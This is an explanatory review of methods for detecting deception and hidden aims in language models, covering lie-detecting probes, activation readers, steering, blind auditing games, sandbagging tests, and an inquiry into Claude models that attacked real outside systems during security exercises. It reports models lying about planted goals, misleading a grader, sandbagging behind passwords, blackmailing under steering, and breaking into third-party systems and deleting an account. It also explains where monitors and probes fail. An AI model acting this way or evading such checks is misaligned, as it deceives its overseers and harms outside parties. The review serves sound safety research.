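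Getting probes to transfer from one kind of lie to another is harder. In *The Geometry of Lies*, probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on five others. In six of the 30 pairings of training and test datasets, they did worse than chance, tending to score honest responses above lies. One possible reason is that models represent deception in many ways at once. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, erased the direction in activation space that it relied on, trained another, and repeated this until no useful direction remained. They found about 20 such directions in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Using a separate probe for each kind of deception may not solve this. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only eight of 16 cases.

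*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questions whether behaviour that researchers label deceptive really is. It compares a poker player who bluffs with a dog that has learned to whine at the door whenever it wants to play in the garden. The owner thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no view about what the owner thinks. In one of the paper's machine learning examples, a model that summarises loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It ended up describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The model may have worked out how to fool the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit, and a researcher who labels its summaries "deceptive" is assuming the first explanation.

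Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give two more reasons to doubt that a model's false statements are deceptive. Researchers often get a model to say false things by giving it a fictional role, and like an actor speaking false lines, it may not be trying to fool anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to find out which explanation holds. Investigators would therefore need to rerun experiments under varied conditions before they could trust the labels for a probe.

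Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection by training Qwen models to have a hidden habit and deny it, so that their lies could be checked. One model acted on the belief that its user was a woman but said it did not know the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, which suggests that it had acquired the belief and not just a stock denial. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing would score 0.5. The 2025 type of probe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for and 0.52 on the trained lies. The researchers' own probe, which read the activations as the model answered "did you lie in the last message?", scored 0.81 on the prompted lies and 0.65 on the trained ones.

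A monitor that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. They acknowledge that some circularity is unavoidable. Researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they can already detect the lie, so the test excludes lies that nobody can detect.

### Probes on agents' tool use

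A later study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), got much better results. It aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not they are meant to mislead. The researchers trained their probes mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the output of a tool, so the labels do not depend on guesses about the model's mind. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and the more elaborate probes read many tokens across six layers.

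They then tested the probes on agents working with tools. Each agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task as well. After every tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by a ready-made answer. They measured suspicion as the difference between the probe's scores for "no" and "yes". On two sets of simulated tasks, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the steps after the side task began, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

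Those monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and a probe might not beat a monitor that could. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the same runs they tested it on, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. More important for investigators, the side task was an explicit instruction in the agent's prompt. An agent that departs from its instructions for its own reasons might show weaker signs of this in its internal activity.

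The study also tested eight models trained to lie, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of its own, by asking each about its hidden goal. The most elaborate probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 across the eight, compared with about 0.75 for the earlier study's probes on that study's own set. A much simpler method that used no probe did as well, with a median of 0.913. It compared the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie.

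Whether a probe catches a false denial can depend on whom the model is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model, in the character it adopts with free users, arguably does not believe it has the goal. A tester who posed only as a free user would therefore have missed that the model was misleading enterprise customers.

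In the test-network case, investigators could ask the agent whether it had stayed within its instructions and probe its activations for signs of lying as it answered yes. If the probe flagged the answer as a lie, that would suggest the agent knew it had broken the rule. Otherwise, the agent may have honestly misread its instructions, or the probe may have missed the lie. Either result would be evidence about what the agent believed it had done, but wouldn't show why it left the network, because it may have known it was breaking the rule and left for some other reason.

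### Sparse features

A probe can only detect what its designers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns without labels. It is a small network in two parts: an encoder turns the activations into a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where h is the original set of activations, ĥ the rebuilt version and z₁ to zₘ the strengths of the features. The first part penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Someone, usually another language model, then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "login details". The name is a guess from examples, and some concepts have no feature of their own.

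Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied this at the bank Barclays to agents that are about to use a tool. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each action, converted them into sparse features, and trained probes to predict whether the agent needed a tool and how risky the next call would be. An ordinary probe on the raw activations predicted better, but Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse features because a bank's auditors can see which named features set off an alarm. They also deleted the most important features and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They note that this tests the monitor, not the agent. A feature can affect the probe's prediction even if the agent didn't use it to decide anything.

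### Models that describe activations in words

An activation reader is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one kind from a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens into a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and added the recorded activations to the copy's own at those positions. They trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the instructions the model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded passage.

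The resulting oracles could sometimes extract secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word it was trained never to say. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed coded instructions while hiding them, and the oracle did only slightly better than the earlier methods, at 59% compared with 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method, which was having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

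Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty, because they were not trained to do so. They add that simply prompting a model worked well for detecting made-up facts, so an oracle may be unnecessary for some everyday problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an investigator would learn nothing beyond what is in the transcript.

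Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The first turns a set of activations into a short written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the explanation alone. Training rewards both for reducing

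‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the explanation and AR(z) the second model's reconstruction. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable. They stay readable largely because both models first learn from ordinary summaries. The NLA can also produce false details, such as when its explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an investigator cares about.

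One such claim is that a model has recognised a test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned an evaluation. The Jerusalem Post reports that this happened in 16% of trials in a test of destructive coding, although the model had not mentioned the test, and in 26% of problems from a public coding benchmark. In ordinary use of Claude's website, it happened less than 1% of the time. Because a single mention was enough, even a small error rate per explanation would produce many false positives, so the low figure for ordinary use is reassuring. The measure also fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should if it tracks recognition.

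NLAs can suggest reasons that are missing from a model's stated reasoning. In one training task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. It wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead one. Investigators hope to find reasons like this, but an NLA's explanation might be fabricated, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to form hypotheses and test them by other means.

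### Swapping activations

Activation patching is the swap used in causal abstraction, applied to a large model. Suppose investigators want to know where the agent in the test network registers that the configuration file is missing. They record its activations in a run with the file missing and in an otherwise identical run with the file present. Then they repeat the second run, overwrite the activations at one layer with those from the first, and see whether the agent now tries to leave. They usually look only at its next action, because the two runs soon diverge after that. A simple measure of the effect is

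share restored = (P_patched − P_present) / (P_missing − P_present)

With the fictional figures from the re-runs, the agent leaves 80% of the time when the file is missing and 12% of the time when it is present. If the swap raises the 12% to 60%, it restores (60 − 12)/(80 − 12), or 71%, of the difference. In that case, the transplanted activations carry enough information to produce most of the effect.

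The investigators should also swap in the other direction, putting the "file present" activations into the "file missing" run. If departures fall only from 80% to 70%, the agent must have the information elsewhere too. The "file missing" activations would then be nearly sufficient to cause a departure but far from necessary. Even a strong result in both directions would locate the information without ruling out other explanations that fit the same results.

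### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, as Lindsey did to insert concepts, instead of copying them from another run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their direction by editing an NLA's explanation. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's activations at one token:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. They first tried this on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 usually finished with "rabbit". The NLA suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme before it began the second line, so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. The researchers noted that the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

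Their next experiment avoided that problem and tested a simple departure from instructions. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations did mention the reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and used the edit to steer the model at a single token in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit contained nothing about which number to choose. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

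This is strong evidence that the reward caused the behaviour. The researchers changed the model's behaviour by removing the line, then changed it again by altering the model's representation of the line while leaving the text alone. The case is a toy example, and they say the behaviour is brittle, so other wordings might give different results. But the study meets most of the standards needed for investigating a real departure.

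In 2026, researchers at Anthropic steered a Claude model by strengthening a representation of "desperation", and the model resorted to blackmail more often in tests. This shows that the representation can promote blackmail, but it may have played little part in unaltered runs, because strong enough steering can make a model do things it would otherwise do for quite different reasons. To show that the representation caused the original blackmail, researchers would have to reduce it from its natural level and see the blackmail rate fall, without disrupting the model's other work.

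A direction that detects a property may also be the wrong one for changing it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that success in detecting deception did not match success in controlling it. Even an accurate probe's weights therefore cannot replace evidence about causes.

### Attribution graphs and the addition example

Patching and steering test one idea at a time, while an attribution graph maps the main steps between a prompt and an answer. To build one, researchers first train sparse features that approximate what the model's layers compute. They then run the model on a single prompt and record which features are active. For each pair of features, they estimate the earlier one's contribution to the later one by multiplying the earlier one's strength by the rate at which the later one changes with it. They discard weak links, group similar features, and trace the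 paths that lead to the answer. Because the links are estimates made partly with a stand-in for the model, the researchers then suppress some features in the real model to check whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The researchers' graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the calculator's. The NLA's explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An investigator with only the transcript could easily have inferred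 that the model had hidden the discrepancy deliberately.

The best-known graph, which Anthropic published in 2025, shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum, about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

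The model had no apparent reason to lie about how it did the sum. Anthropic's researchers suggested that it had learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and had separately learned to do addition by whatever method gave the right answers. A false explanation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of concealment. But the model explained this sum only after answering, so the example is weak evidence about reasoning that a model has to write out before it answers.

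These graphs take a lot of work, and each covers one prompt. The researchers who studied the addition example said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. An agent's decision to leave a network may depend on thousands of tokens of earlier work, far more than a two-digit sum involves.

### The dispute over what interpretability can deliver

Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on a model's behavior are not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Some researchers therefore think that verification will be impossible without interpretability. Dario Amodei argued for interpretability in a 2025 essay, comparing its goal to a brain scan for AI models and hoping that it would reliably detect most of their problems by 2027. Barez and colleagues are more guarded and say it is unclear whether current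 interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that matter most.

In early 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and they cut back their work on sparse autoencoders. Later that year they gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They now prefer to start from a practical problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. They took this approach in their shutdown experiments on Gemini, which did not examine the model's activations. Nanda does not expect interpretability to find deceptive models reliably, but he thinks it is worth having as one safeguard among several.

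Other critics think a full mechanistic explanation is out of reach. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect an explanation of its workings to be short enough for a person to understand. They pointed to years of investment with few practical results. They still support some study of model internals, but favour work on broad patterns of activation, including probes and steering, over the search for individual mechanisms.

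The ambitious programme's methods are young, and the addition example would have seemed out of reach a few years earlier. Supporters can cite this progress, but it is weak evidence that the methods will work on an agent's whole train of thought. The results on probes fit the DeepMind view better. Probes have improved quickly on tasks where researchers could check the answers, and in the hidden-goal test an even simpler method did just as well.

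How much an explanation has to cover depends on the claim. To show that a promised reward led Opus 4.6 to give an even number, the researchers had to identify one piece of information, change it and watch the answer, without understanding the rest of the model. A developer who claims that a model has no hidden aim has to cover far more of the model, because the probe may have missed the aim and it may never have appeared in the NLA's text. Cooney and colleagues think a claim like "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has such a goal" is well beyond current detectors, though detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit.

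The critics' doubts therefore apply most strongly to attempts to certify a model before release. After an incident, investigators know which action to explain and roughly when the model settled on it, and they often have only a few possible reasons to distinguish. They can recompute the activations from the saved transcript if the transcript is complete and the developer has kept that version of the weights.

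## Blind audits of models with a planted hidden aim

Before a model's release, an auditor usually has no incident to explain, and may not know which actions to examine or whether the model has a hidden aim at all. If the auditor reports one, nobody can check the report against a known answer. Researchers therefore plant an aim themselves, in what they call an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a secret aim or habit and not to reveal it. A second team, which does not know what the first team planted, has to find it. The first team can then check the second team's answer.

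A blind audit is the most direct test of whether auditors learn more by reading a model's internals than by questioning the model and watching what it does. The organisers can give some auditors black-box access and others white-box access to the same model, then compare how often each group identifies the hidden aim.

### Anthropic's audit game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025. They gave a language model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something broader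 than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the three teams with fuller access detected the hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim.

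The result doesn't show how much studying the model's internals helped, because the winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability tools, yet they describe the losers as the team "denied data access". The data was unusually revealing, since it included documents about the biases that the model exploited. A developer searching its own training data for a real hidden aim would be unlikely to find anything so explicit, and an outside auditor would probably never see the data. To measure the two effects separately, the organisers would have needed one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but no weights.

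### Agents as auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent identified the same model's hidden aim in about 13% of attempts. When a supervising agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Parallel investigations can compensate when a lone auditor settles on a wrong idea early and never recovers.

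Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues compared methods for extracting secrets from models. They trained models to know something, use it and deny knowing it, including the secret-word model that researchers later used to test activation oracles. Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues it, worked best in most of their settings. This is a black-box method, but an outsider can use it only if the service lets users write part of the reply. Methods that read the activations also recovered some of the secrets. The study measured what each method could extract in a fixed test, so it did not show whether an auditor planning its own investigation would benefit as much.

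### Fifty-six models with planted habits

Sheshadri and colleagues took up that question with far more models. Their AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours among them. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One is a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another is faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect.

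The 56 models include four for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests that had supposedly revealed the behaviour in PRISM-4, a fictional model whose role all 56 play. Many of the models then confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected the confessions and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method trained the models to copy rewritten answers. The stricter one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it produced models that confessed less.

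The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a set amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if another model judged any of them correct. They ran 16 audits of each target model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

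| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor gives the model raw text outside any conversation and sees how the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The three best tools were black-box methods, and they beat plain chat only when a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts and ran them all.

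In one case, user sampling in effect recovered part of the training data just by querying the model, which bears on the earlier doubt about such data. The planted behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Auditors who could only chat with the model rarely noticed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, it kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

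White-box tools, which read a model's internals, helped less. For the models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate hardly changed. After the stricter concealment training, auditors with white-box tools did three to four percentage points worse than those with chat alone. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools. In a document-trained model biased against the regulation of AI, the auditor found the bias in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, compared with eight with sparse autoencoders and one with chat alone. The auditor found it in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

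How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. With a helper, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the document-trained models with milder concealment training, probably because those models could revert to writing the documents they had learned from. On the conversation-trained models with stricter concealment training, auditors succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Black-box tools did better than white-box ones here, but finding about one in five of the hardest cases, with ten guesses at each, is far short of the routine success that Seth and Sankarapu said would change their view.

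### Why a tool can work alone and not help an auditor

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the tools' output contained clues to the planted behaviour. Some tools supplied good clues but still did not help the auditor, partly because it often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the auditor never called the tool. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

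Tools can also mislead auditors. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated. Petri's standard tests concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and auditors who read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as auditors who had only chat. The auditors with summaries noticed models that deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but noticed models that withheld information to protect animals in 37 audits, compared with 60.

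Activation oracles pose a similar difficulty. A researcher who planted a secret word can see which of the oracle's answers is right, but an auditor looking for an unknown aim has to decide which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that reliable confidence scores would let auditors set doubtful answers aside, but acknowledges that some confident answers would still be wrong.

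Even a good clue may not lead an auditor to the right hypothesis. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests. Anyone who already suspected the fakery would have seen the connection, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for faked solutions. Checking a clue against a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer, so a tool can do well in a fixed test and badly in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between the two results may narrow as agents become more capable.

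### Causes of ordinary behaviour

Barez and colleagues report in their survey that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, give interpretability agents no clear gains. They cite *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied why a model did something unexpected in ordinary use, without planting a hidden aim. This is closer to the problem an investigator faces.

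Karvonen and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of prompts and had an agent pick out odd behaviour. The agent then edited the prompt to find the cause, comparing 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining some code and claimed that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names evidently caused it. The agent runs these re-run experiments automatically, and a full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

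The researchers then gave a second agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They used only clear cases, in which the edit had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both target models and for agents based on models from three companies. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings.

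The agents took notice of the tools, and the output sometimes helped them, but cases in which it misled them or left out what mattered offset these gains. The output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

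That is a serious weakness for anyone trying to verify a reason, but the study is a limited test of white-box methods. The agents could only read activations. The researchers excluded steering and patching because an agent that can intervene can more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues also say that the same kinds of tools clearly helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. AuditBench supports this for activation oracles on some models, but found little benefit from sparse autoencoders. The survey's summary is therefore accurate about predicting the effects of edits but too broad for audits in general.

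Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models on the results of many such edits. The models became better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour, including in the hint experiment, which had not been part of their training. The researchers do not claim that the models were introspecting. An investigator who has access to the model can run the edit anyway, without asking for a prediction.

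### Innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the auditor could not falsely accuse an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game led by AISI that did include innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

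Two of the models were hiding abilities. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless its prompt began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was the indentation of the text that listed its tools. It failed when the indent was four spaces and regained its ability when the indent was two. The red team could use these passwords to prove that the abilities were still there. The other three models were not hiding abilities, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

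In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and wrote that it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

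These scores mean little by themselves, because guessing by coin toss would get no more than one model right about 19% of the time, and no more than two right half of the time. How the methods failed is more informative. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to copy the answers of a real weaker model. An automated reader of transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The blue team also tried prompts that might restore hidden abilities, along with irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, but these often raised the scores of models that were not hiding any.

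The probes were arguably the most useful method in the first phase. They gave Cedar clearly elevated deception scores across many tasks. But they also fired on Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and failed on Oak. The blue team could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception, so it gave them little weight. Its verdicts would have been better if it had known when to trust the probes.

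The blue team's most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a task, then check whether its scores on that task jumped. Cedar's did, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak, whose scores on the hacking exercises would have risen by about 35 points. Baobab also gained 10 points on the science test, so a jump does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly for removing sandbagging, which a developer can do without first detecting it.

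### How far planted aims resemble real ones

A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant an aim alters a small, readable part of a model, and that an agent comparing activations from before and after can often infer what the training was about. An unplanted aim might develop gradually over a vast range of tasks and leave no such trace. The document-trained models had also learned explicit descriptions of their own behaviour, which a model with an unplanted hidden aim might not have. The auditors in these games also knew there was probably something to find.

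In other ways, planted aims may be harder to find. The red team designed Cedar and Oak to defeat the blue team. It also directly trained them to underperform, so they did not need to work out in writing when to underperform. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own might reveal those reasons in its chain of thought. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its abilities, making it harder to catch than one that responds to a password.

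Many of the planted traits are habits, not aims. An auditor who finds that a model flatters everyone has not learned what aim the model has, if any. The 2025 Anthropic game came closer to testing for aims because the teams had to name a single aim that explained dozens of odd habits. But naming an aim does not explain a particular incident. If an audit revealed that the agent in the test network aimed for high scores, investigators would still have to re-run the incident with full marks guaranteed to learn whether that aim was why it left.

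An audit that finds nothing also leaves room for a hidden aim. How far it should reassure anyone depends on d, the share of such aims that the audit would detect. Suppose the chance of a hidden aim was 10% beforehand and the auditor never reports one that isn't there. After an unsuccessful search,

P(aim | nothing found) = 0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

If d is 86.6%, the rate for text completion on the easiest AuditBench models, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If d is 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. Nobody knows which value of d is closer to the truth for a model whose aim arose by itself.

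Repeating an audit helps less than it would if each attempt were independent, because an auditor tends to miss the same things each time. If 16 audits each had an independent 22.2% chance of success, all of them would fail only about 2% of the time. But auditors who could only chat rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic because of that limit, and repeating the audit would not remove it. White-box tools can have blind spots too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that, after further training, fail to report particular concepts. If the hidden aim involves one of those concepts, querying the same oracle more often will not uncover it.

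## Anthropic's inquiry into its models' attacks on outside systems

Investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check theirs against, because nobody planted the reason for it. Anthropic faced this problem in the summer of 2026. It accepted the reason its models gave for a series of attacks, then tested that reason, and within six weeks lost most of its confidence in it.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. The company explained that the models had believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September its researchers wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it said it believed.

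### The attacks and the first explanation

In these exercises a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Anthropic's evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting its target, a fictional company, to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security firm's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule,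 went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

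Whether these attacks departed from instructions is debatable. "You have no internet access" describes an environment without forbidding anything, and none of the prompts limited where the model could look for the flag. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asked outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead. The argument for calling the attacks departures depends on an unwritten rule that permission to attack a fictional company does not extend to strangers.

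Several facts supported the July explanation. The prompts contained a false statement, the models kept repeating it in their reasoning, and exercises of this kind often include realistic details. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. But the same post included evidence that fit the explanation less well. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had then reasoned its way out of this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

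In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributed the problem to how evaluations are supplied, since one partner had built all four environments. The open connection was necessary for the harm, but it does not explain why the models used it as they did. An investigator who stopped there would have learned nothing about what the models might do with the next open connection.

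### Four methods and how far Anthropic trusts them

The September assessment combined four methods. Researchers read the chains of thought alongside the actions. They cut transcripts off at chosen points and questioned the model as if somebody had interrupted the exercise. They edited transcripts and re-ran the model from the edited point, with another Claude model simulating the outside systems' replies when a re-run lasted several turns. They also examined activations with NLAs and with a "template lens", which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

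Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in each method. Models leave things out of their reasoning. Their answers depend on how a question is worded, and "What's going on?" often gets a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Edits cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly. Re-runs start partway through, so a model may continue misconduct simply because the record already contains it. NLAs can fabricate, and the lens only scores single words. Other models graded most of the outputs, which were too numerous for people to check. The researchers are therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

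They add that they trust the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the July error came from assuming the chain of thought was accurate. Experience may help a reader notice evasions, but it does not make a model's account of itself more faithful. The assessment's most informative results come from comparing what Mythos 5 wrote with other sources, such as a fresh copy's interpretation of the same evidence.

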